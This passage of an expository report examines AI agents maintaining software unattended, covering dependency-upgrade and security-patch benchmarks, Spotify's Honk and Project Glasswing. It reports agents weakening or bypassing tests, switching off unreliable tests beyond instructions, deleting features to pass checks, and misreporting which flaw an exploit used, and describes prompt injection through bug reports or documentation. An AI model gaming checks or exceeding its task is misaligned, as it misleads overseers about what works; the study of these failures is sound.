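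Another approach is to treat the program's past behavior as the specification. The system runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and looks for differences. This takes little effort and protects features that nobody meant to change. In one experiment in Wu and colleagues' review, extra tests generated during the repair reduced new breakages in 16 of 19 relevant cases. They also helped complete a partial repair in two cases but made matters worse in two others. Past behavior includes the bug, however, so a test based on the faulty program can fail when the bug is fixed.

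Someone also has to judge whether a difference between two patches means that one is wrong. An audit called PatchDiff compared 877 agent patches that had passed their tests with the human repairs of the same bugs, and found suspicious differences in 260. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 patches wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51. They had the human repairs for comparison, which an unattended agent would not have.

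Formal specifications go further by stating in mathematical terms what a program must do, so that a tool can search for violations or, in the best case, prove that there are none. The evidence for using them is thinner. One method in the same review found wrong patches by searching for violations of written contracts, but only on small programs that already had contracts. Another needed no description of the particular program and checked only for crashes and illegal uses of memory. It rejected 321 of 427 bad patches, but adding it to a repair tool led to just one more bug being fixed. Such general rules cannot be used to decide how many clips a search should return. Somebody could write a specific rule for that, but would have to revise it whenever the courts or the police changed their requirements. Complete specifications suit what Lehman called S-type programs, which do not include the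 software for a camera network.

Expert reviewers have the same difficulty when they don't know the project. In another study that Wu and colleagues describe, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches. Each patch received five judgments, and all five agreed for only 118 patches. None of the developers maintained the projects, so they had to work out the code's purpose by reading it.

Someone other than an engineer can supply the missing knowledge. The sergeant could have answered an agent's question about 2:30 a.m. as easily as he answered hers. But the agent would have had little reason to ask while every test passed.

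## Updating dependencies and migrating code

A program can break when its owners install a new version of a library, even if they change nothing else. By convention, the first number in a library's version goes up when its authors make a change that may break programs written for the old version. For example, the file-finding library glob renamed a function between versions 8 and 10. A break like that is easy to notice because the program fails when it calls the function by its old name.

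Other breaking changes are harder to see because every name stays the same. A library for connecting to the code-hosting service GitLab changed the numeric type of its IDs from int to int64, and a program that used it had to change the type wherever it passed an ID along. The database ArcadeDB depends on the query engine Gremlin, in which adding one to the largest 64-bit integer gave a result in version 3.7.4 but causes an error in 3.8.0. Somebody will usually have relied on a detail like this, whether or not the library's developers promised it. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, and Spotify cites it as a reason automated changes to a large codebase quickly get complicated.

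### What update bots do

Dependabot and Renovate are the best-known update bots. They compare a project's list of dependencies with the public registries and, when a newer version appears, open a pull request that updates the version number in the list. If the change passes continuous integration, a person or a rule that somebody set up earlier merges it.

The bots do not make the changes that an update requires in the program's own code. In the glob project, Dependabot raised the version number in the first commit. In the second, a human contributor corrected the import, the call and the test that used the old function.

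Even an update that needs no repair can go unmerged for a long time. Spotify found that when it sent the same automated change to many repositories, the owners could take weeks or months to merge most of the pull requests.

### DepBench

Luo and colleagues built a benchmark called DepBench to test whether coding agents could finish the dependency updates that bots cannot. They collected 4,660 pull requests that a bot had opened, a person had added code to, and a project had merged. After checking, they kept 203 as tasks. Of these, 68 come from JavaScript projects, 65 from Java, 40 from Go, 20 from Rust and 10 from Python.

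Real pull requests often mix an upgrade with unrelated work, so the researchers split each one into the version change, the developer's repair and the changes to the tests. They then ran the project in four states and kept the task only if all four gave the required result.

| Dependency | Developer's repair | Updated tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | No | No | Pass |
| New version | No | Yes | Fail |
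| New version | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Old version | Yes | Yes | Fail |

The first state shows that the project worked before the upgrade. The next two show that the upgrade breaks it and that the developer's repair fixes it. The last rules out tasks that an agent could pass without upgrading anything.

Each agent started with the old code and an instruction to upgrade, and had an hour. It could download libraries and read their documentation, but the test environment blocked the project's own pages, which contained the answer. The agent never saw the updated tests. The table shows how many of the 203 tasks each combination of model and harness solved, with one attempt per task.

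| Model | Copilot CLI | Codex | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 (49.3%) | 99 (48.8%) | 70 (34.5%) | 81 (39.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88 (43.3%) | not tested | 84 (41.4%) | 79 (38.9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57 (28.1%) | not tested | 57 (28.1%) | 53 (26.1%) |

With GPT-5.5, the choice of harness made a difference of 30 tasks. No combination solved 65 of the tasks.

These rates describe only the hard cases, because Luo and colleagues left out every update that a bot could complete alone. An agent's success rate over all of a program's updates would be much higher. The tested models are also no longer the newest. The researchers used GPT-6 Astra to help classify the failures but did not test it on the tasks. They also did not test any open-weight models, which an owner can download and run on its own machines, so DepBench offers no direct evidence about how an agent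 would perform on a network without an internet connection.

### Why the agents failed

Language models also labelled the causes of the 1,262 failed runs, and a run could receive several labels. The two models that worked independently agreed only moderately, so the counts are rough.

The most common label was incomplete migration, which applied to 36.5 percent of failures. In the GitLab upgrade, for example, Codex and Copilot CLI, both running GPT-5.5, changed the outer layer of the program to the new numeric type but left a helper function deeper in the code that converted the numbers back to the old type.

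The upgraded program ran but behaved wrongly in 31.5 percent of failures, and the agent had misdiagnosed the problem in 28.6 percent. The agent never made the upgrade in 154 runs, and it weakened or bypassed tests in 71.

The Gremlin upgrade failed for a more debatable reason. The same two agents added code that restored the old arithmetic, but the hidden test expected the new error because ArcadeDB's developers had accepted the new behavior. An owner whose users relied on the old results might have preferred the agents' version.

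In 142 of the 203 tasks, the developers had to change the expected results or sample data of existing tests. An unattended agent would have only the old tests, so both allowing and forbidding it to edit them would carry the same risks as in bug fixing.

Luo and colleagues then wrote a short set of instructions, DepUpgrader, to counter the failures they had seen. It directs the agent to read the migration guide for the exact version, search the whole repository for uses of the old interface, and search again after the last edit. With it, Copilot CLI solved 115 of 203 tasks instead of 100, and Codex solved 105 instead of 99. These were the same tasks whose failures had inspired the instructions, and Codex's gain of six could be chance. Still, a page of instructions takes almost no effort to add, and Copilot CLI's larger gain suggests that some of the failures came from careless searching.

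### SWE-Chain

Each DepBench task starts from code that people wrote. *SWE-Chain* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to build each upgrade on its own previous one. The agent takes the role of a library's developers. It receives an old release and a description of the next one, and edits the code to match. It then receives a description of the following release and has to start from the code it just produced. Each step begins in a new session, without the earlier conversation.

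The benchmark has 12 such chains from nine Python packages, including the web framework Flask and the testing tool pytest. Each chain covers 10 to 17 releases, for a total of 155 upgrades. Hidden tests taken from the real releases check every step. If the code fails to load, the agent gets one chance to repair it.

The researchers report two main scores. The resolving rate is the share of tests for the new release's changes that pass. Precision falls when the agent breaks tests that worked before the step:

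precision = new tests passed ÷ (new tests passed + working tests broken)

A precision of 80 percent therefore means the agent broke about one working test for every four new ones it got right. The fourth column below gives this ratio for each precision figure.

| Model | Resolving rate | Precision | Working tests broken per 100 new ones passed (approx.) | Cost per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.8% | 80.6% | 24 | $150 |
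| GPT-5.5 | 57.5% | 80.1% | 25 | $131 |
| GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | 38.1% | 49.9% | 100 | $20 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 (open-weight) | 20.2% | 34.2% | 192 | $10 |

Across all nine combinations of model and harness, the average resolving rate was 44.8 percent and the average precision was 65.4 percent. Results varied between packages, from an average of 68.5 percent of new tests passed on the easiest chain to 23.3 percent on the hardest.

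Claude Opus 4.7 finished its chains with about 92 percent of tests passing. The developers' own releases failed fewer than 0.25 percent of their tests in the same setup, so a library in the state the agent left it would be a poor dependency. The most expensive agent cost $150 a chain, or around $12 per release, so cost is not the obstacle.

When Lam and colleagues varied the detail in the task description on a single pytest chain, it affected precision more than the choice between the two best models. With a description that only stated the problems to solve, Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 7.8 percent and GPT-5.5 had 9.5 percent. When the description also stated what the new release should and should not do, precision rose to 88.1 and 92.1 percent. GPT-5.4 had written these fuller descriptions from the release notes and the developers' finished code. Nobody maintaining a live system has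 the finished code of the next version, so a person, or another model with less information, would have to specify what the release should and should not do.

### Spotify's fleet of programs

Large companies have a different problem, because they have to make the same change in thousands of places. Spotify runs thousands of small programs, mostly in separate repositories, each owned by a team. Spotify wrote in 2023 that one upgrade of the Java software they run on used to take eight months and about 2,000 partly automated pull requests.

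In 2021 the company began investing in its Fleet Management system. An engineer writes a small program that edits code, and a tool named Fleetshift runs it on every chosen repository and opens the pull requests. A second tool merges each pull request if the tests pass. A third monitors for failed releases after the merge and alerts the author of the change if there are too many. The author decides whether the change may merge automatically, and teams that own repositories can opt out if they give a reason. In 2023 only about 50 repositories had opted out.

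Spotify keeps one shared list of library versions for its Java programs and tests that the listed libraries work together. To upgrade a library, an engineer changes one line in the list, and nearly all the backend services receive the new version within days. The list also speeds up security fixes. When the Log4j vulnerability became public in 2021, Spotify patched 80 percent of its backend services within nine hours.

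By 2023 Spotify's system had merged over 300,000 changes, 75 percent of them automatically. By 2026 the total had passed 2.5 million, "the vast majority" without a human in the loop, according to the company's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* (2026). Ordinary scripts, not language models, made most of these changes. The scripts had run for years before Spotify tried agents in 2025, and by that autumn its agent accounted for only about 1,500 merged pull requests.

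Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025), however, describes how the company's script for updating Java dependencies grew to more than 20,000 lines because of special cases. Few teams had the skill to write anything more ambitious. Spotify's agent, known internally as Honk, follows written instructions instead of a script, and the rest of the system is unchanged. Spotify estimates that this saves 60 to 90 percent of the time on migrations such as moving data programs to a framework version with breaking changes.

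Spotify's coding agent, Honk, runs in a closed-off environment and cannot submit code itself. Before the system opens a pull request, it builds the program and runs the tests, and then a second model compares the change with the instructions. *Background Coding Agents* (Spotify, 2025) reports that the second model rejects about a quarter of the agent's sessions, usually because the agent did more than it was told, such as tidying code or switching off unreliable tests. The agent recovers in half of the rejected sessions. Spotify had not yet measured how often the second model is right. The company considers a change that passes every check but is still wrong to be the most serious failure, because reviewers find it hard to spot among thousands of similar changes.

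### What had to exist first

Before any of this could work, Spotify needed to know what code it had and who was responsible for it. It could search all its code and the records of its running systems, so an engineer could find every program that used a given library. It put the settings of its cloud services under version control alongside the code. It wrote missing tests and gave many programs automatic canary releases, in which a few machines receive the new version first. It also rebuilds and reinstalls most of its programs every week, changed or not, to catch broken builds early.

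Backstage, Spotify's software catalog, records each program's owner and documentation. Both engineers and the agent use it, and the agent can look up a program's owner and message that team.

The company also reduced the number of technologies its teams may use. Spotify says its agent does measurably worse in parts of the codebase where teams have made their own technical choices. In one migration, the company wanted to retire two heavily used sets of user data that about 1,800 data programs read directly. The programs used three frameworks. According to Spotify's account, teams wrote such varied code in one framework that the engineers could not cover all the cases in one set of instructions, so they gave up on using the agent there.

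The other two frameworks were more uniform but had almost no tests, so the agent could not check its work. The engineers first gave it a guide written for people, and it guessed wrongly which old fields matched which new ones. They then listed every match in tables. Where the choice depended on how a team used the data, they told the agent to leave the field alone and add a comment for the owners. Spotify merged 240 of the agent's pull requests after the owning teams had tested them by hand, and estimates that the agent saved ten weeks of engineering work.

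The figures come from Spotify, which sells Fleetshift and Honk to other firms. *Honk Is Not Magic* (2026), a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that Spotify told investors about rising AI use without defining its measures, and that nobody on the call asked how often the company had to undo changes. It credits the results to 15 years of infrastructure investment. That seems right, and Spotify's engineers say much the same about their own preparations.

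### Other companies

In a comparable effort that Google described in 2025, three developers spent a year on 39 migrations. Most of the work was widening identification numbers from 32 to 64 bits, the same sort of change that the agents failed to make in the GitLab task. A language model generated about three quarters of the 595 changes the developers submitted, and they estimated that the work took half as long as before. In 2024 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the company had used its own AI tool, which it also sells, to upgrade more than half of its production Java systems in under six months, and that developers had shipped 79 percent of the generated changes without editing them. Developers remained responsible for the changes in both programs.

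The web-hosting company Vercel has gone further in removing reviewers, though for everyday changes rather than migrations. It had found that pull requests waited 29 hours on average, and that people approved more than half of them without a comment and 18 percent in under five minutes. A language model now rates the risk of each change for about five cents, and Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* gives the result in its title. Before the trial, the company decided what would end it, including a sharp rise in the number of changes it had to undo.

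Two of Vercel's rules do not depend on the model. Files with a designated owner always need human review, and any change to 100 or more files counts as high risk. A large migration would easily reach 100 files.

### The upgrade that passed its checks

In September 2026 Spotify disclosed a failure of the kind it had worried about. Tyson Singer, its head of technology and platforms, writes in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* (2026) that an automated dependency upgrade earlier that year passed the company's checks, failed in production and affected users. He does not name the library or say whether a script or an agent prepared the upgrade.

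Passing tests are weak evidence that this kind of change is safe. A project's tests mostly exercise its own code and cover only part of what a library does. In a study of Java projects cited by Luo and colleagues, Hejderup and Gousios planted faults in libraries that the projects used directly, and the projects' tests caught fewer than half.

InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) summarizes Spotify's report that AI had more than doubled the number of changes the company merges each month. Singer thinks Spotify's quality problems come from the pace of change outrunning the systems for measuring and maintaining quality, not from poor AI-written code. Even if the share of bad upgrades stayed the same, doubling the number of upgrades would double the number of bad ones.

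Spotify is now strengthening its safeguards, expanding its rollback capacity and scheduling automated changes during the working hours of the teams that own the programs. Spotify had already described the working-hours rule in 2023 for automatic merges, and Singer does not explain why the company needed it again. The rule may not have covered newer kinds of automated change, or it may have covered the merge but not the later release.

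A city without engineers could copy the better tests and the rollback. The rule about working hours would not help it, because the rule exists so that someone who knows the program is at work when an upgrade fails. If the city's agent installed a faulty video library, it would have no more help during working hours than at night or on a weekend.

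## Patching security holes

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its owner never allowed, such as reveal stored video or run an intruder's commands. Many vulnerabilities are ordinary programming mistakes, and agents repair them in much the same way as other bugs. But a vulnerable program usually works normally for its users, so they don't report the flaw, and the first person to find it may be a criminal.

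### From discovery to installation

Suppose the video software library the city uses has such a hole, and an attacker could take control of a server with a specially crafted video file. Because outside developers wrote the library, the fix goes through five stages before the city is safe.

1. **Discovery.** Agents have sped up this stage the most. In mid-October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes, one group of agents picked out the 7 percent of the code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security. A second group listed 2,308 possible flaws there within 12 hours, and a third reproduced 1,724 of them in 30 hours.
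2. **Report.** The finder tells the library's developers in private, so that they can prepare a fix before attackers hear of the hole. By convention the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). People usually check the findings before anyone sends them. At OpenAI, security researchers review every exploit (a working attack), every patch and every severity rating.
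3. **Patch.** The developers write a fix or accept somebody else's. In spring 2026 the serious flaws that Anthropic's model had found took two weeks on average to patch. Software vendors needed 52 days in 2021, according to a count by Google's Project Zero that Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) cite in *PATCHBENCH*, though the two figures cover different software.
4. **Release.** Many owners get open-source software from a distributor, which tests and packages it. In October 2026 the kernel's developers closed a hole that could give a remote attacker full control of some servers. The repair changed four lines and was ready by the middle of the month. On 31 October two large distributors, Ubuntu and Red Hat, still listed their systems as vulnerable, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports.
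5. **Installation.** The owner installs the new version on every machine. In November 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gave federal agencies three days to close a hole in the remote-login program OpenSSH that attackers were already using. That is a deadline and not a measurement. Spotify closed the Log4j hole on most of its backend services within nine hours, but few owners have its tools.

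An agent could take over much of the fifth stage for the city. It would watch for new releases, install each on one server, run the tests and, if nothing broke, install it on the others. This is attractive because there are so many fixes. Microsoft issued nearly 1,100 security fixes in its November 2026 release, compared with about 100 a month the year before, according to Hackaday. Of the roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities that had received a catalog number in 2026 by then, about 200 were on CISA's list of those under attack, so an agent with little time for testing could start with those.

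### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a two-year contest to see whether machines could find and patch security holes on their own. The rules prohibited human interaction, as the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), notes. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, and seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code for them.

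Together the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and cost about $152 per task. At the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37 percent of the flaws and patched 25 percent. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final patched 68 percent of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68 percent of all the planted flaws and 80 percent of those the systems found.

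The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. They produced 11 patches for these flaws, all in Java, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The lack of C patches matters for a camera network because video software is often written in C or C++. Programs in these languages manage their own memory, and a mistake in doing so can let an attacker take over the machine.

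Shen and colleagues cite a later study of patches written by the winning system, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, and by the general-purpose agent Claude Code. The patches could pass every automatic check, but between 16 and 38 percent of them were wrong.

### Patches for real projects

Google's agent CodeMender began patching live software at about the same time. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the agent had contributed 72 security fixes in six months to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code.

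In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source programs. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the program still builds, that the crash is gone and that the tests still pass, and attaches the patch to the private report. According to *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), Google engineers also review the proposed patches as a temporary measure. The project's maintainers then decide whether to use the patch, and they can refuse all AI-written code.

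OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the system validated and patched 948 flaws in the Linux kernel during the October run, each of which would let an ordinary user take full control of the machine. The computing cost $1.2 million. When the work ended after ten days, 61 of the flaws had a patch in the main kernel, another 43 had patches waiting to go in, and 299 were under public discussion. Hackaday credits the finished patches to other contributors, so they may not have resulted from OpenAI's reports. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful attacks, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had exploited a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to test.

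### Project Glasswing

The largest public record of what happens after security flaws are found comes from Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because attackers could misuse it. In the first month, the partners found over ten thousand serious flaws, mostly in their own software, where outsiders cannot follow the repairs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June.

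Anthropic also scans open-source programs itself and publishes the counts. The May figures below come from its first report and from a message by Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, that quoted the public tally. The later figures come from Anthropic's (2026) update of that tally.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
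| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Installed by users | not counted | not counted |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one grew from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Most of the possible flaws have not reached a maintainer. Anthropic pays six outside firms to reproduce and assess findings, and says this human review limits how fast the work goes. By November the firms had examined 6,376 findings and confirmed 94 percent. That was only a sixth of the total, so nobody knows whether the rest would be confirmed at the same rate.

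VulnCheck, a security company that sells vulnerability data, judges the record much more harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the counts differ because 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 figure includes every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report.

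VulnCheck also argues that duplicates rose from two to over 1,600 because other people find and fix the bugs while the reports wait. That seems to be a misreading, since Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck's complaint about the quality of unchecked reports is stronger. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without review by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for raw findings. VulnCheck says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

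Good reports also take time to handle. Messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, rose from about nine a month to roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports many JavaScript projects, stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October 2026. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of this work and needed a rest. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

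Companies patch security holes faster when they maintain the code themselves. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch over 2,100 holes. Anthropic attributes this speed mostly to customers not having to go through volunteers. A city agent would have the same advantage with the city's own search program, but it would still have to wait for the video library's maintainers to fix that code, or patch a private copy and then maintain it.

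### Why one crashing input is a weak check

If human review is the bottleneck, an owner might drop it and apply an agent's patches directly. Whether that is safe depends on how the agent checks them. The usual check runs the patched program on a proof of concept, an input that triggers the flaw and crashes the unpatched program. The patch passes if the program no longer crashes.

Shen and colleagues first tried this check on an existing benchmark, SEC-bench, which has 300 C and C++ flaws. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3 percent of the tasks. The researchers doubted the score for two reasons.

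The models might have remembered the developers' patches, as with SWE-bench Verified. The researchers measured how closely two patches match by comparing the edits and the code around them, ignoring comments and wording. On average, 25 percent of the patches from three agents were extremely similar to the developers' own, compared with 11 percent when the same models wrote patches without an agent's access to the whole program.

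The other was that the agents often patched the place where the program crashed without fixing the underlying mistake. This happened in mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. Its compiler translates a Ruby program into simple instructions, which its virtual machine carries out. When a program calls a function with up to 14 arguments (the values it passes in), the compiler puts each argument in its own slot. With 15 or more, it packs them all into a list and puts the list in one slot. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine which arrangement the compiler used.

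For one kind of assignment, the compiler has to allow for two extra arguments, so 13 ordinary arguments make a total of 15. One line set the limit to 13, but a later line still compared the number of arguments with 14. When there were exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler therefore didn't pack them into a list. The virtual machine counted 15 arguments, treated the first as the address of a list, and read memory it should not have accessed.

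The crash report listed the virtual machine as the location of the crash. The developers fixed the compiler, while the agent made the virtual machine check that the first argument was a list. The agent's check stopped the crash, but other routines in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way, and a similar operation on arrays still read the wrong memory. The check also fails when the first argument happens to be a list. The virtual machine then treats the contents of that list as the complete set of arguments and returns a wrong answer without an error.

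### PatchBench

For their own benchmark, Shen and colleagues chose 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects in which the correct fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report. They moved each old flaw into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it so a memorized patch would no longer fit. Close matches with the developers' patches then fell to almost zero. They also wrote or corrected the reference patch for every task by hand.

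The researchers checked each patch in three steps. It first had to stop the original crash. It then had to withstand related inputs, generated by fuzzing, that set off the same flaw, typically a few dozen per flaw. Finally, it had to give the same results as the reference patch on harmless inputs and pass the project's tests. An agent solved a task only if its patch passed all three steps. The researchers ran Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck, the top three systems from DARPA's contest, with newer models.

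| Agent | Stops the original crash | Also stops related crashes | Solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
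| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |

The three best agents stopped over 97 percent of the original crashes but solved just over half of the tasks. Across all 11 agents, testing patches only on the input that caused the original crash overstated success by a factor of 1.83. It also ranked some agents in the wrong order, because GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved fewer tasks.

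Sixty-seven of the tasks went unsolved by all 11 agents. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 a task increased Codex's score only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent. Of its 81 patches that stopped the original crash but still failed, 41 had just added a local check near the crash, as in mruby. Some agents instead removed the feature, a form of overfitting familiar from ordinary bug repair. Buttercup stopped one overflow in a network-analysis program by deleting the code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

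Agents would do better on everyday holes than in this test, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause is hard to find. They also ran every model at medium reasoning, and newer models may score higher. But the strict checks were still too lenient, since the researchers found by manual review that 7.1 percent of the Codex patches that passed had left part of the underlying flaw in place.

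An unattended agent would have no reference patch to compare its own with. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) instead compares the patched program with the vulnerable one, on inputs that do not crash the vulnerable version. In one example, a wrong patch to the smart-card software OpenSC stopped the crash and passed the project's tests but rejected every valid file name, so running both versions on any valid name reveals the error. On the paper's test set, the comparison raised the share of such patches caught from 6 to 64 percent, and to 79 percent when a language model suggested the inputs.

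The comparison also flags good patches, because developers sometimes deliberately change how a program treats harmless inputs. Sarker and Lahiri therefore want a developer to review each difference. An agent working without a developer would have to choose between installing a patch that may have broken something and leaving the hole open.

### An opponent who looks for the errors

Mistakes in security patches do more harm than other mistakes because attackers look for them. If the city's agent only partly fixed the clock fault, an operator might miss a clip once a year, but after a partial security fix, an attacker could try similar inputs until one worked, much as the fuzzing tools did in PatchBench.

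A public patch also shows attackers where the hole was, and every owner who hasn't installed it is still exposed. OpenAI expects that even weaker models may be able to write exploits once a flaw becomes public, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars*. After the kernel's developers fixed the remote hole of October 2026, the researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that offered the feature involved, and saw what looked like attackers scanning for them. Keeping a flaw secret until it is patched also protects less than it used to. The OpenSSH team has seen other researchers independently find bugs that AI tools had already reported, so it now releases fixes more often instead of saving them up.

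Attackers can also plant harmful code in software that the victim will install, which is called a supply-chain attack. In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of the company SolarWinds installed an update in which spies had hidden a back door. The update came from the real supplier with a valid digital signature, so checking the signature would not have helped. An agent that installs every update within hours closes known holes quickly, but it would install a compromised update just as quickly. Waiting a few days gives others time to notice the problem, but CISA's deadline for the OpenSSH hole was only three days.

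In 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that remote logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. Although no test had failed, he traced the delay to a back door in xz, a small compression library, before most Linux users had received it. The contributor who planted it had spent over two years earning the maintainer's trust. A well-instructed agent might also investigate such a small delay, but its owner would have to give it a reason to do so.

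Attackers can also target the maintenance agent itself. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it cannot always tell them apart. An attacker can therefore try to control the agent by putting instructions in text it will read, such as a bug report or a library's documentation. Developers train models to resist this and limit what the harness allows, for instance by keeping release credentials away from the agent that reads outside text. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, and many companies also have a person approve sensitive actions. In unattended maintenance, an instruction that fooled every agent between the bug report and the live server would take effect without any human review.

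### Whether agents favor defenders

Optimists argue that defenders can search for holes before attackers do. Defenders have the code, permission to test it and, for now, better access to the strongest models. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that since August 2026 business customers have been able to get the findings of Anthropic's Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. Mozilla fixed 271 holes in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with an older model two versions earlier. Anthropic expects developers to eventually catch such flaws before release. There is also little sign so far of mass attacks on the flaws that models have found. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic.

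The concern is that faster discovery of flaws outruns patching. An attacker needs only one unpatched hole, and a working attack on the kernel costs about $1,279 at OpenAI's prices. Anthropic warns of a risky period in which people discover flaws quickly and patch them slowly. Its count of reported but unpatched flaws has tripled since May, which fits that warning. The low number of known attacks is less reassuring than it seems, because many of the flaws are still secret and attackers may start exploiting them only once the details are public.

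Both arguments can be right, but for different owners. Mozilla writes Firefox, tests it and sends the updates to its users, so finding holes faster helps it at every stage. An organisation that runs old devices, or programs that their makers no longer maintain, faces just as many newly discovered holes but doesn't get the patches.

The imaginary city can rely on other people's patches for its operating system, browsers and video library, and an agent that installed them promptly would keep it safer than a team that took a month. Its own search program and camera recorder have no outside supplier, so its agent would have to find, fix and check every hole in them alone. If the agent tested each patch only with the input that revealed the hole, the results from PatchBench suggest that it would record nearly all the difficult holes as closed, but that about four in ten of them would still be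 open or would have been patched in a way that broke something else.

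## Whether code survives a long series of agent changes

An agent that maintains software without human engineers has to work with the mistakes it left in earlier changes, and within a few years it may have written much of the code it reads. SWE-bench and most other benchmarks reset the code after every task, so their scores are weak evidence of how well an agent can maintain code it has already changed many times.

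### A small risk repeated 200 times

Suppose the city's agent makes 200 changes a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of breaking something without anybody noticing. If the changes are independent, the chance of a year with no unnoticed breaks is 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. If the risk is 0.1 percent per change, the chance rises to 82 percent. To have a 95 percent chance, the risk would need to be about 1 in 3,900 per change.

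These agents would be hard to distinguish on an ordinary benchmark. On 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, the agent with a 1 percent risk would cause about five unnoticed breaks, and the one with a 0.1 percent risk would most likely cause none. The benchmark's tests would also miss those breaks, so the tasks would be counted as successes.

Real changes are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance of a clean year. The chance falls if the agent reads its own faulty code and copies the mistaken assumptions. If the risk per change rose steadily from 1 percent at the start of the year to 3 percent at the end, the chance of a clean year would be about 2 percent. The chance rises if the mistakes are concentrated in a few systems. If the agent never broke anything in half of all cities and had a 2 percent risk per change in the other half, the average risk would still be 1 percent,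 but 51 percent of the cities would have a clean year.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a later change fixes an earlier break, and it gives a misspelled label the same weight as a lost day of footage.

### Replaying eight months of a project

Researchers can measure part of this risk by having agents work through a real project's history. For SWE-CI, the benchmark with an architect agent and a programmer agent, Chen and colleagues began with 4,923 Python projects that had tests and at least three years of active maintenance. They looked for stretches of history in which a project's dependencies did not change, and kept the 100 longest that they could still build and test. These average about eight months. Because the dependencies stay fixed, SWE-CI leaves out dependency updates, which are a large part of real upkeep.

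After each round of requirements and edits, the researchers calculate the normalized change, which shows how much of the gap to the developers' later version the agents have closed. If the code passes at least as many tests as it did at the start, the formula is:

normalized change = (tests passed now − tests passed at the start) ÷ (tests passed by the later version − tests passed at the start)

If it passes fewer, the formula is:

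normalized change = (tests passed now − tests passed at the start) ÷ tests passed at the start

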